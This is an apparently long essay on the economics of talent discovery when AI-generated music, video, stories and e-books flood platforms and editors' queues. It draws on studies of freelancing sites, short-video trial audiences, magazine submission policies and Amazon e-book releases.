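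Better financing would reduce the damage but not eliminate it. With half the pool still machine-generated, the efficient threshold is about 67, human novices hold 14 percent of places, and average talent is also 67. Charging a fee for the trial would work even better, because people who know their work is worthless have no reason to pay $1.5 million to have it tested, unless they gain something from the trial itself or hope to get lucky.

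Machine-made tracks could realistically make up half of uploads, going by Deezer's counts, but their share of trials is much lower because they get so little of the listening.

The assumption that nobody can tell the two apart is also too strong, though not absurd. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) covers a study in which AI-generated and AI-assisted tracks together made up nearly 40 percent of new music. Submitters had labelled about a third of those tracks as human-made. If a service removed every track with an honest AI label and had no other way to check, about 18 percent of the remaining tracks would still be AI-generated or AI-assisted. If all of those are treated as worthless, the threshold is 41 and human novices get about 10 percent of places. This probably overstates the loss, because some AI-assisted tracks are good songs by human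 newcomers.

Good machine output could do more damage in this model than worthless output. If studios could use a synthetic performer with a reliable talent of 60 for free, none would cast a novice with an expected talent of 50. Discovery would stop, and average talent would fall from 72 to 60 as the veterans retired. Trying novices would still be worthwhile for the industry as a whole, with the same gain of 120 points against a loss of 10. Audiences would benefit as the price of a point of talent fell from $80,000 to about $67,000, but they would never see another new performer with a talent of 95.

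### A test on four decades of hiring

In *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022) looked for this pattern in a "superstar" labour market with four decades of frequent performance records. They estimated the ability each experienced worker had shown by the time a new firm hired them, and compared it with the ability of recent novices.

More than a fifth of these hires were less able than the average recent novice. Around 40 percent, including that fifth, were "mediocre", meaning they fell below the hiring threshold that would maximize the workforce's average ability in the long run. The researchers blame firms' lack of cash, which makes a safe, experienced worker more attractive than a novice who might turn out much better.

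In the simple model, nobody below the average novice should find work, so the employers did worse than the model predicts. They may have known less about the candidates than the researchers could work out from decades of data. But the share of mediocre workers is lower than in Autor's example, where 60 percent of veterans are below the efficient threshold of 80. The sample covers only people who were changing employers, who may be weaker than those whose employers kept them.

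Peeters and colleagues estimated that replacing the mediocre hires with novices would raise the average ability of the workforce by a modest 0.1 standard deviations. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 50 to 80 increases average talent by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The evidence supports the direction of the model's prediction, but suggests that losses in a real market, before any flood of machine-generated content, were smaller than in the worked example.

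### Long contracts

Long before streaming, record labels partly solved this problem with contracts that often cover several albums. IFPI (2016), the international trade body for record companies, put the cost of launching a major new signing in a big market at between $0.5 million and $2 million, which the label might never recover on a given album. In Terviö's terms, the later albums let the label keep part of a successful artist's value before rivals can bid for it.

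The labels need their successful artists to make up for the rest. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Music and streaming final report* (2022) that only 30 to 40 percent of the major labels' active UK artists were profitable. It expected another 5 to 10 percent to become profitable within five years. Under traditional deals, artists make long commitments and sometimes sign over their copyright in exchange for money up front.

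These terms have moved in the artists' favour. Average royalty rates for new artists on major labels rose from 19.7 percent in 2012 to 23.3 percent in 2021, according to the CMA's *Music and streaming final report executive summary*. The CMA's *Music Streaming Executive Summary* reports that new artists are also more likely than before to get shorter contracts. These changes help artists who get signed, but the model predicts that they also make labels less willing to take risks, since labels keep less of each success.

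Up to 2019, at least, the major labels were not taking fewer risks on new acts. They signed 153 in the UK that year, 38 percent more than in 2010, and the industry's spending on finding and developing artists had grown since 2012. But streaming was helping the industry recover from piracy, and that recovery may have hidden any effect of the weaker terms. In any case, long contracts help only the newcomers a label has already noticed, and 153 acts a year is very few compared with the tens of thousands of human-made tracks that arrive on a streaming service every day.

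### Paying for one's own trial

Most newcomers now release music without a label. They pay a distributor such as TuneCore or DistroKid a fixed monthly or yearly fee to put their songs on streaming services, and they keep the revenue. In terms of Terviö's model, these newcomers pay to perform, so the problem it describes ought to shrink.

Evidence from another kind of platform suggests that newcomers don't always accept lower pay to get a trial. In *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) studied data-entry workers on a large freelancing site, where a novice can get a trial by bidding below the employer's budget. Only 17 percent of inexperienced applicants bid below it.

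The researchers tested whether bidding low would have worked. They sent four applications to each of 703 jobs, two from novice profiles and two from profiles with a work history. In each pair, one application asked for the full budget and the other for 80 percent of it. The low bids drew more replies, and the effect was larger for novices. By their rough calculation, a novice who always bid low would earn twice as much in the first year as one who always asked for the full budget.

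Novices avoided bidding low mostly because they thought employers would take a low bid as a sign of poor work. Ahmed and colleagues told some of 481 novices that the employer would not judge them by their price. Of those, 20.5 percent bid low, compared with 5.5 percent of the novices who got no information. Telling novices how well they had done on a test task also led more of them to bid low, but only among those who had done well. Lack of money was therefore only part of what kept novices from paying for a trial. Learning on their own how employers view low bids would have taken a typical worker about 200 applications and $290 in fees.

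A musician can't copy this strategy, because streaming subscribers pay nothing extra for any song, so a newcomer has no price to cut. The distributor's fee doesn't serve the same purpose as the $1.5 million payment either, because it is small and doesn't depend on how good the song is. Someone who uploads a thousand machine-made songs on one yearly plan pays almost nothing for each, so the fee deters them less than it deters a singer releasing one song.

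### Cheaper production, weaker signals

AI tools cut the cost of production. In the worked example, a novice pays 37.5 percent of the film's cost. If the film cost $4,000 instead of $4 million, the novice would pay $1,500, which many more novices could afford. Terviö says the failure is worst where production is expensive and early information about talent is poor. Cheap tools should therefore help newcomers with the first of these problems.

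Free recording software lowers only part of the cost of signing a new artist. In IFPI's 2016 breakdown, recording and video together made up about 40 percent of the cost of a major signing. The largest item was marketing and promotion, at $200,000 to $700,000, which better recording software doesn't reduce.

Generative AI has made it harder for employers to judge freelancers by their applications. Before AI writing tools spread, a carefully written application told an employer something about the freelancer. Using data from coding jobs on Freelancer.com, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimate in *Making Talk Cheap* that an application one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. After the tools spread, employers gave tailoring far less weight, and it no longer predicted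 who would finish the job successfully.

Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications carry no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often, partly because able workers tended to have higher costs and lost out when employers could compare only price.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers responded after Freelancer.com gave some of its users a button that wrote their cover letters. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent, while the correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which depends on past jobs, rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in overall hiring or wages, so any harm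 lay in who got the work.

Freelance coding differs from pop music, but listeners and editors also judge unknown work by signs of effort. A clean recording or a professional-looking cover used to show that somebody had cared enough to spend money on the work. If anyone can produce both in a minute, the safest remaining sign of quality is a track record, which newcomers lack.

AI may also remove some of the ways beginners earn their chance. *Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, describes junior workers who get training in exchange for doing menial tasks, which AI increasingly does instead. An illustrator who learned the trade by drawing backgrounds for a better-known one was making this exchange, as was a musician who played on other people's jingles. In the paper's model, the effect on training depends on how much more a fully trained person produces than a novice who can barely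 outperform AI.

### The listener as the studio

Recording and distribution are now nearly free, so trying a newcomer mainly takes somebody's time. Autor's slides allow for this by describing the cost of discovering talent as "capital or just attention". *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the economics of creative work, says that the cost of producing work has collapsed while the supply of attention has not, and expects attention per piece of work to fall.

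A listener who plays an unknown song is in much the same position as the studio that casts an unknown actor. The listener risks three minutes on a song that is probably worse than a favourite, and if it is wonderful, most of the benefit goes to the singer and to the people who hear it later. So listeners, like studios, have a reason to try too few unknowns, even when the musician has already paid for recording and distribution.

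Listeners may have less incentive than studios to try unproven talent. A star can make only so many films a year, so studios in the model run out of performers rated 90 and have to choose between one rated 50 and a novice. A hit song doesn't run out, because a million people can play it at once. Without curiosity and boredom, listeners might never try an unknown artist. The time it takes to try a new creator's work also varies by art form, from a second for a picture to hours for a novel.

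Newcomers can advertise, but so can everyone else, and the money goes to the company selling the ad rather than to the listener who risks time on an unknown singer. A streaming service has better reasons to try out new singers than a listener or a label does. It keeps the subscriber whichever singer turns out to be good, and it can divide the listening among many people, each giving three minutes.

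## How platforms and editors test unknown work

A service that wants to try out newcomers' work has to choose who sees it first. Its recommendation system can't help much, because nobody has watched a new video yet. Services usually handle this cold start problem with trial exposure, which means showing the work to a small audience to learn whether people like it before deciding whether to show it to more.

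### The trial audience

Zou and Xu (2026), in *After One-Click Video*, describe the process from a producer's perspective. Zou's team has made short videos for more than ten years. A platform first shows an unknown creator's video to about 100 people who may be interested. If it does better than the average for similar videos, the platform shows it to about 500 people, then to larger groups, until it fails at some stage. Zou and Xu give these numbers only as illustrations.

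Instagram describes a very similar process. It used to rank recommended reels, its short videos, mainly by how an account's followers responded, so accounts with the most followers often reached the most people. In 2024, Instagram's *Helping Creators Find New Audiences* announced a replacement that shows every eligible reel to a small audience likely to enjoy it, whether or not those people follow the account. The best performers go to a slightly wider audience, the best of those to a wider one still, and so on. To be eligible, a reel must be original, have no visible watermark and follow the site's guidelines.

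Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) reports that the change was complete by February 2025, but does not give the size of the first audience or the result a reel needs to pass. Creators can also run a trial themselves by posting a reel only to people who don't follow them, then deciding whether to share it with their followers.

TikTok said in 2020 that follower counts and earlier hits are not direct factors in its recommendations, though a creator with more followers will still get more views from those followers (Tubefilter, 2020). Whether a viewer finishes a long video counts for much more than whether the viewer and creator live in the same country. In March 2025 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, opened a website that explains its recommendation algorithm (TechNode, 2025). Douyin says its stars emerge from a kind of open audition in which ordinary users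 choose them (Ganhuoku, 2025). It also reviews a video more often and more strictly as the video's audience grows.

All three companies have an incentive to tell creators that anyone can break through, and outside data partly support the claim. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) found that creators outside the top group have relatively higher odds of a hit on a short-video platform than on a traditional long-video one, and that a single creator's results vary more from video to video. But views on the short-video platform are also concentrated on the top videos, so more creators get a hit without views being spread across more videos.

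*Crafting Tomorrow* (Saket, Agarwal and Mehrotra, 2024) describes how new posts are tested on ShareChat, a short-video app with more than 180 million monthly users and about 2 million new posts a day. ShareChat reserves slots in users' feeds for new posts and guarantees each one a minimum number of views. The system uses viewers' reactions to learn a list of 32 numbers that places the post near the users likely to enjoy it. Once the list stops changing much, the post is "mature" and competes with all other posts.

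If the guaranteed minimum were 100 views, ShareChat would need 200 million trial views a day, slightly more than one for each of its monthly users.

### What extra views did for small creators

Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, analysed two experiments that a large Asian short-video platform ran in 2022. They defined small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99 percent of the platform's creators. For two weeks the platform gave extra weight in its rankings to 480,048 randomly chosen small creators and ranked another 480,353 as usual.

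The favoured creators got 266 percent more exposure and gained 290 percent more new followers, so each view probably brought in about as many followers as before. They gained followers by reaching more people, which fits the Music Lab finding that popularity affects what people try much more than what they keep. The follower figure is imprecise, though, and the real gain could be anywhere from about 130 to 450 percent.

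The benefits were also very uneven. The estimates imply that a third or more of the added followers went to the roughly 1 percent of small creators who already had far more views than the rest. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a platform favoured every small creator at once, because the extra views had to come from someone else's videos.

Creators responded to the attention by uploading 5.9 percent more videos, with no clear change in the rate at which viewers liked them. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes a related risk. In its model, a newcomer's expected audience depends on early exposure and the chance of winning a larger audience later. If both are small, promising newcomers gain little from effort and put in less of it. The platform then sees weak work, concludes that newcomers are weak and tests them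 less, which reduces their incentive further.

Creators in the experiment who got nearly four times the views posted only 6 percent more videos, which suggests that exposure increases effort slightly. Two weeks may be too short to show the full feedback loop between exposure and effort. The loop could also matter more for newcomers deciding whether to start, but the experiment included only existing accounts.

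A second model, in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), gives platforms another reason to test too little. Creators know their own ability and the platform doesn't, so able creators can hold out for more attention than they need. The platform limits this by raising its standard for everyone. As a result, some creators it would show if it knew their ability get no attention, and whole categories of content can disappear.

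### Why more works could break the trials

Zou and Xu argue that the system of trial audiences will fail if new works multiply far enough. Their argument starts from the cost of a trial view, which takes a few seconds of somebody's time and brings back a little information about quality. Users have a fixed amount of time, so the platform has a fixed number of trial views to hand out each day. More works therefore means less information about each:

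$$I_{\text{per work}} \le \frac{c\,\varepsilon X}{N}$$

Here *εX* is the number of trial views available in a day, *c* is the average information from one view and *N* is the number of new works. If *N* rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the platform learns at most a tenth as much about each work.

When uploads increase, a platform can keep the same number of trial viewers per work, but its users then spend more of their time on untested work. If they now spend 10 percent of their viewing time on untested videos, ten times as many uploads would take up all of it. The platform can instead show each work to fewer people, but then the results depend more on chance. Suppose viewers finish a good video 30 percent of the time and a mediocre one 20 percent of the time, and a video passes if at least 25 percent of its viewers finish it. With 100 viewers each, about 89 percent of the good videos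 and 13 percent of the mediocre ones pass. With ten viewers each, about 62 percent of the good videos and 32 percent of the mediocre ones pass.

Zou and Xu then use Bayes' formula to show that even an accurate trial does badly when good works are rare. Suppose 90 percent of good works pass and only 10 percent of mediocre ones do. If 5 percent of entrants are good, the share of good works among those that pass is

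$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 32\%$$

If only 0.05 percent of entrants are good, the same calculation gives less than 0.5 percent.

If 500 of 10,000 entrants are good, a trial that passes 90 percent of good works and 10 percent of mediocre ones lets through 450 good works and 950 mediocre ones. If 990,000 more mediocre works enter, the trial passes the same 450 good works and 99,950 mediocre ones. In this example, the flood doesn't change a good newcomer's chance of passing the first round. The harm comes afterwards, because the next round has to find room for 72 times as many works. A platform that could run three independent, equally accurate rounds would still end up with about 27 percent good works, but it would need a hundred times as many trial viewers in the first round.

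Zou and Xu simulated three rounds of testing to see what happens when a platform can't find the good works. Each work in a round was shown to 100 viewers in the first, 500 in the second and 2,500 in the third, and the total number of viewers in each round was fixed. Good works made up 5 percent of entrants at the start, and the flood added only mediocre ones.

| Volume of new works | Good works as a share of the top pool |
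|---|---|
| Up to 3 times | almost all |
| 10 times | about 12% |
| 100 times | about 0.1% |
| 100 times, with good works growing just as fast | about 10% |

In the last row, good works are still 5 percent of entrants, so the whole decline comes from smaller trials. Three rounds of testing then only double the share of good works.

The simulated results are even worse if producers design their works to pass the test. Trial viewers mostly judge the cover and the first three seconds, and a mass producer can study what works there. When volume triples and all the added works barely pass the bar, good works make up only about 7 percent of the top pool.

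Zou and Xu acknowledge that they invented every number in the simulation. They had no platform data and based their account of how trials work on their own industry experience. When they halved or doubled one parameter at a time, the increase in volume needed to push good works below half of the top pool ranged from about threefold to fortyfold. When they doubled three parameters in the platform's favour, it ranged from fiftyfold to nearly two hundredfold, but users then had to spend 20 percent of their time on trials. The direction of the result is solid given the premises, but the tipping point is very uncertain.

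Zou and Xu considered increases in volume of up to a hundredfold, based on the experience of Zou's own team. The team used to take five days to make a five-minute science video, and with AI writing the animation code it could make twenty a day if nobody checked the quality. That is one team's maximum speed, and a platform's total would rise as much only if similar producers came to dominate it. No platform has published figures. The nearest real measurement is from music, where daily uploads to Deezer have not quite doubled since the start of 2025. Deezer is a subscription service and so outside the argument's scope, but a doubling would be within the range that the simulated trials can handle.

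### How firm the premises are

Trial views may reduce watch time less than the argument suggests. In the other experiment that Hu and colleagues analysed, the platform hid half of all small creators' videos from 4.5 million viewers for eleven days in December 2022. Those viewers watched 0.33 percent longer than 9 million others who saw the normal selection, or about 19 seconds more on a 95-minute day. By crude extrapolation, carrying all the small creators would reduce watch time by about 0.7 percent, and carrying ten times as many would reduce it by about 7 percent. A 7 percent loss would be very unwelcome to a platform, but survivable. However, nearly all the small creators of 2022 were people, and viewers might have less patience for a feed of mass-produced videos.

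Users' total time can also grow somewhat. Instagram reported that time spent on video grew by a double-digit percentage in the year to late 2024. Growth like that would help absorb a one-fifth increase in uploads, but would make little difference if uploads grew tenfold.

A platform can also get more information from each view by choosing the trial audience well, which raises *c* in the formula. When a jazz fan skips a jazz video, the platform learns more about the video than when a random person skips it. Instagram and ShareChat both personalise their trials. Heavy users might also make good testers. In the viewing experiment, hiding small creators' videos raised watch time among light users but not among the heaviest ones, who account for about half of all views. The gap between the two groups is only just statistically significant, so this is weak evidence at best.

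Most of the weight in Zou and Xu's argument rests on another premise, that viewers are the platform's only source of information about quality. If software can learn something from the work itself, the formula gains a term that doesn't shrink:

$$I_{\text{per work}} \le I_0 + \frac{c\,\varepsilon X}{N}$$

*I₀* is the information the system can get from a work's picture, sound and text before anyone has watched it. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024), a mathematical paper on recommendation, remarks that a system able to accurately predict where a new work belongs would not need a cold start phase.

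By 2024, Saket and colleagues had compared three ways of giving a new ShareChat post its starting list of numbers: choosing them at random, averaging those of successful posts in the same genre, and using a model that analyses the post's images, audio and text. They scored each method by how often it picked the right video from a pair in which the viewer would finish only one. The genre average scored 60.5 percent and the content model 63.1 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

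So most of what content analysis achieved came from knowing the genre. Still, the small improvement over the genre average carried over to real users. Among posts that received their guaranteed views, 76 percent reached 500 views with the content model, against 72 percent with the genre average, and engagement per view rose by nearly half. AI models have become far better at interpreting video since then, so *I₀* is probably larger now. But a model that learns from past successes will probably still tend to favour newcomers who resemble them.

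Machine screening before release is a cruder version of the same idea. Zou and Xu object that software can tell whether a video meets a minimum standard but not how good it is, so it would block rubbish and let through the much larger mass of competent filler. They would have software apply that standard to videos people watch to meet a need, and have trusted people judge works watched for their own sake. Their claim about software is only an assertion, and ShareChat's results are weak evidence against it. But *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) takes a similar view of scientific papers, arguing that software can usefully catch fake citations or results that don't reproduce, but that the proposed signals for judging a paper's value lack good justification.

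A platform can also reduce *N* by screening the sources of works, as Amazon did in 2023 when it limited each self-publishing account to three new books a day. If uploads rise tenfold, the filter doesn't have to be very good. Removing 80 percent of the added works leaves 2.8 times the original volume, and the simulated trials still work at that level. If uploads rise a hundredfold, the filter would have to remove 98 percent of the added works to keep the volume about that low, and wrongly rejecting even a few honest newcomers becomes a serious problem.

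### Editors with a queue

Magazine editors also test unknown work. An editor learns far more from one story than a platform does from one swipe, but can test far fewer stories. Sethi (2026), in *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping*, writes that a short story a language model produces in minutes takes a person hours to read and evaluate.

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine that accepts stories from anyone all year round, faced a flood of machine-generated submissions early. Its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions on 20 February 2023. Willison (2023) records that 38 percent of that month's submissions had been spam that led to bans. Other editors had told Clarke that magazines that paid better and were always open to submissions were suffering most, because websites about making easy money sent people to them. According to *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction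 Scam That Hurts Publishers* (Burke, 2024), Clarkesworld received about 1,100 ordinary submissions a month in 2023, plus more than 500 machine-made ones. At Asimov's, another science fiction magazine, the monthly total rose from about 700 to 1,088.

Clarkesworld reopened the month after the closure that Zou and Xu cite as a sign that entrances are narrowing, and it has stayed open. Clarke explains how the magazine manages this in a 2025 post on the same blog as *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026). Every story now goes through an automated check that Clarke wrote and keeps secret. Suspicious stories go into a separate queue that only Clarke reads. If Clarke is certain that a story is generated or plagiarised, Clarke bans the author. If Clarke is only 99 percent sure, Clarke rejects the story and flags the author for future checks. Stories sent to the separate queue by mistake go back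 to the main one, and the magazine has published some of them.

The check keeps surges away from the other readers so they can go on reading everyone else's work. It was never meant to save time, and it has given Clarke a good deal of extra work. A real writer caught by mistake waits between a few hours and a couple of weeks longer for an answer. With this arrangement, the magazine has got through waves significantly worse than the one that made it close submissions.

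Clarkesworld's 2025 figures are somewhat encouraging for newcomers. The magazine received 14,805 submissions, excluding those that led to bans, about 130 more a month than in 2024. Suspicious stories rose by about the same amount, so ordinary submissions apparently held steady. Of the 14,805, 179 stories (1.2 percent) reached the second round, 20 fewer than the year before. Clarke attributes the drop to editors, who are pickier than the magazine's volunteers, doing more of the first reading. Acceptances still rose slightly. The figures don't separate first-time writers from established ones, so it's unclear whether unknown writers did as well as before.

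The first wave consisted of wholly machine-generated stories from outside the United States. Now the typical story is partly generated, and the United States is the main source. Partly generated stories are harder to judge with certainty, and every doubtful one takes up Clarke's time.

Other open calls have made different choices. Diabolical Plots, a small fiction magazine, opens for a short window and takes one story per writer. Steffen's *DP Submission Window, and "AI" Writing Policy* set out this format for 2023, along with a rule against AI writing. *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)* reports that the magazine received 1,797 stories, rejected 1,676 in the first round and accepted 25. Uncanny Magazine bars authors who used AI without disclosing it. Strange Horizons has never asked a writer for proof and still judges stories much as it always has, but it acknowledges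 the fear that an editor might prefer a simulation and cut off the supply of developing writers.

Scientific conferences have more submissions and less time to review each one. The AI conference NeurIPS (2026) ran every submission to one section of its 2026 meeting through a commercial AI detector. It rejected 178 of them, or 18.4 percent, without review, and asked for evidence that people had done substantial work on another 123. Nearly a third of the submissions were therefore rejected or questioned over who had written them before any reviewer judged their quality.

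Some publishers stopped taking open submissions. Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) describes a run of "indefinitely closed" notices after 2023 and a move by editors towards sources they already trusted. This protects editors' time but puts unknown writers at a disadvantage.

### When effort was the filter

None of these editors needed such a system before 2023, because writing a story took days or weeks and few people would do that for a small chance of publication. Zou and Xu make the same point about video, which used to be hard enough to produce that platforms got a first round of selection for free. That difficulty was always an imperfect test of talent, because it also kept out talented people who had no money or spare time.

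The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that the effort needed to pass a barrier is a useful signal of ability if it is easier for able people, so that only they find it worthwhile. Tailored job applications on Freelancer.com were such a signal until AI writing tools spread. Galdin and Silbert used click records to measure how much time went into each application. Before the tools, workers spent more time on better-tailored applications, and those who spent more time were more likely to finish the job. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, which arrived in April 2023, the better-tailored ones had taken less time.

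Galdin and Silbert estimate that before the tools arrived, the correlation between an application's tailoring and the worker's ability was 0.55, which corresponds to about 30 percent of the variation in ability. Everything else employers could see, including a worker's reputation on the site, accounted for about 3 percent, so they had little to fall back on. This is a problem for any market that plans to judge workers by track record instead of effort, since track records on this site were already a poor guide to ability.

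In the simulation without signals, wages fell by 5 percent and workers as a group ended up 4 percent worse off, even though applying now cost them nothing. Employers hired less able people but paid them less, and came out very slightly ahead. They were in the best position to repair the system but had almost no reason to. Viewers and listeners may also have little reason to act, since they lose little when one good newcomer goes unnoticed among many pleasant alternatives.

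In science, too, fluent writing is no longer a reliable sign of quality. Moderators at arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day. Data & Society reports that they now face fluent, well-cited papers and must read them carefully to see that they are meaningless. The site received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025, and rejections have climbed sharply since 2023.

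Submission fees would make it more expensive to flood a magazine with stories. Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) quotes Clarke ruling them out because they would sacrifice too many legitimate authors. Mohanraj's *On the Clarkesworld / ChatGPT Thing* argues that even a one-dollar fee would shut some writers out, especially as most stories go to several magazines before one takes them. MetaStellar's *Clarkesworld swamped by AI spam, temporary stops accepting submissions* describes a compromise at MetaStellar. Writers can first publish an essay, review or reprint without payment, then submit fiction for free once the editors know them.

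Limiting each writer to one story is easier on newcomers than charging a fee, because a newcomer with one story can still submit it. The limit stops someone from submitting a thousand generated stories, but only if the editor can tell when one person is using many names.

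## When more entrants mean more good work

Detectors, submission limits and submission closures all reduce the number of works competing for attention. Some economists see a benefit in having more works. If nobody can predict before release which works will be good, releasing more should produce more good ones, a gain economists call the random long tail. The argument also assumes that each added work is another chance at a good one and that audiences find the good ones.

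### Draws from an urn

Aguiar and Waldfogel's *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018) compares new releases to draws from an urn. When recording and distribution get cheaper, society can afford more draws. The gain depends on how well record labels could already pick the best songs.

Suppose there are 3,000 possible songs and labels can afford to release 1,000. Labels with perfect foresight release the best 1,000. If costs then fall and the other 2,000 come out too, each is worse than every song already on sale, so listeners gain little. This is the "long tail" of an online shop, which has room for obscure titles that a physical shop can't stock. Labels that can't predict at all which songs will be good release 1,000 at random and leave out about 20 of the best 30, so listeners gain a great deal when the rest come out.

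Real labels are somewhere in between. Only about one in ten new films succeeds commercially, and the rates for books and music are similar. Music is also a suitable case to study because new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 while recorded music revenue fell sharply.

Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the appeal of digital songs from their market shares in 17 countries in 2011. They used a nested logit, a standard model of how people choose among similar products. They then predicted the appeal of new songs in the United States from information a label could have had, such as the artist's past sales and career length, the genre, and which of about 13,500 labels released the song. A forecasting model fitted to 2010 releases explained 32 percent of the variation in the appeal of 2011 releases.

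Next, they removed two-thirds of the year's new songs from the simulated market in two ways. Removing the songs that proved least appealing cost listeners $0.51 million in consumer surplus, which is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Removing the songs with the lowest predicted appeal cost them $10.09 million, or 19.82 times as much, because some songs with poor prospects had become hits. With revenue and production costs included, the second loss was 11.57 times the first.

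The ratio depends little on how readily one song is assumed to replace another, but it is very sensitive to the forecast's accuracy. A forecast that explains 41 percent of the variation gives a ratio of 13, and one that explains 43 percent gives 7.6. A label's scouts hear the songs and meet the bands, so they probably have information that a formula lacks, although the label's name captures some of it. The true ratio could be well below 20.

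Even with mediocre forecasts, labels would release most of the very best songs. If appeal and forecasting errors both follow normal curves, labels that could explain 32 percent of the variation in appeal would release about 27 of the best 30 songs in the 3,000-song example, and about three-quarters of the best 300. The gain from the extra draws comes from the few hits that labels would have missed.

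The gain is also small in dollars. Americans spent about $7 billion on recorded music in 2011, while the gain was $10 million from the songs added that year and about $43 million from all the songs that cheaper production had added since 2000. The ratio is large partly because the ordinary long tail is worth so little in music, where songs outside the top 100,000 made up less than 5 percent of sales.

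### Did listeners find the good songs?

Extra releases don't help if nobody hears them. Aguiar and Waldfogel point to their finding that new artists and independent labels had a growing share of the best-selling new music. If the extra releases had overwhelmed listeners, these little-promoted acts should have been among the first to suffer. In *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, Waldfogel credits internet radio and online reviewers with giving listeners new ways to find music. He says more releases help consumers "if they can sift through the offerings". He later applied the same reasoning to films, television and books in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, and reports that the data for those industries confirm the findings for music.

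This is good evidence that a tripling of releases need not shut newcomers out. But it comes from a market with about 2.2 million songs on sale, a little over 1 percent of the number on streaming services by 2023. Aguiar and Waldfogel also infer a song's appeal from its sales, so their estimate counts a brilliant song that nobody heard as a bad one.

### When the average gets worse

Cheap recording software let more musicians enter the market without making any of them play worse. AI tools can change the works themselves and attract people who couldn't have made such works before, so the added works may be worse on average.

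A worse urn can still produce more good works if there are enough draws. Suppose that quality follows a normal curve with mean *μ* and spread (standard deviation) *σ*. The expected number of works better than some level *q* is

$$G(q) = N \times \left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{q-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where *N* is the number of works and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a point. In the table, the first market has 1,000 works with a mean of 0. The second has 3,000 works with a mean of −0.5. The third keeps the original 1,000 works and adds 2,000 others with a mean of −0.75, so its overall mean is also −0.5. The spread of each group is 1.

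| Quality above | 1,000 works, mean 0 | 3,000 works, mean −0.5 | Original 1,000 plus 2,000 with mean −0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 926 | 953 |
| 1 | 159 | 200 | 239 |
| 2 | 23 | 19 | 29 |

The second market has about a quarter more good works (above 1) than the first, but nearly a fifth fewer excellent ones (above 2). The counts are equal at a quality of about 1.55, which about 61 works exceed in each market. Each of the top 60 or so places therefore goes to a weaker work in the second market, and every lower place goes to a better one. The lower mean cuts the number of works by a larger proportion at higher quality levels, because a normal curve thins out quickly there. The second market would need about 3,700 works to match the first market's number above 2, and about 5,800 to match its number above 3.

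In the last column, nobody's work gets worse, and the number of good works rises at every level. The number of excellent works falls only if the people who would have made them make worse ones instead or stop creating. That can happen. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI images in an online marketplace crowded out the production of other images, even as the quality and variety of the goods on sale rose.

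A reader who chooses at random does worse in both larger markets. Ten random picks from the original 1,000 works include 1.6 good ones on average, but ten from the larger markets include only 0.7 or 0.8. The economics blog Conversable Economist similarly argues that AI-assisted books bring a modest gain by adding choice in the middle range, provided that readers can easily ignore the bad ones.

The results in the last column are also worse for newcomers than for readers, because the stronger competition that gives readers better work pushes newcomers down the ranking. A human work with a quality of exactly 1 falls from about 159th best to about 239th, so audiences who sort perfectly and look only at the first 200 will never see it.

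### Three times as many e-books

Books provide the best test so far of how this works with AI. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. The May 2026 version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, reports that growth varied widely by genre. Peak monthly releases of travel books in 2025 were about nine times the 2022 peak, while releases of education books did not increase.

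Amazon disputes the total. FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026) notes that the company told the New York Times its internal figures showed less growth but would not share them. The number of new ISBNs, which publishers use to identify books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. But people who publish their own e-books often don't get an ISBN, so the flood could be real but mostly confined to Amazon.

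Reimers and Waldfogel also ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 books through an AI detector. The share with AI text was close to zero until 2022 and passed 60 percent during 2025, roughly the share expected if AI accounted for all the growth in releases. The detector and the release counts are separate measurements, so their agreement makes a large counting error less likely.

To see how much people read the books, Reimers and Waldfogel drew a random sample of about 331,000 titles, with equal numbers from each category and month, and counted the customer ratings each had by April 2026. In older data, the number of ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with sales seven months after release. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so the researchers projected every book's count to six years after release. The projection is least reliable for the newest books, some of which had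 been out for only four months, and it assumes that AI books will keep gaining ratings at the usual pace.

Average use fell after 2022, and it fell more in categories where releases grew faster. Books with AI text received about 61 percent fewer projected ratings than other books in the same category and month. They also had lower star ratings and did worse on an alternative measure based on sales ranks.

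Books lower in each category's ranking improved. Among books ranked below about 600th in their category and month, a 10 percent increase in releases was associated with about 12 percent more ratings for the book at a given rank. The top 200 showed no detectable change. The first version of the study, which used narrower bands, found no gain in the top 100 but gains below it.

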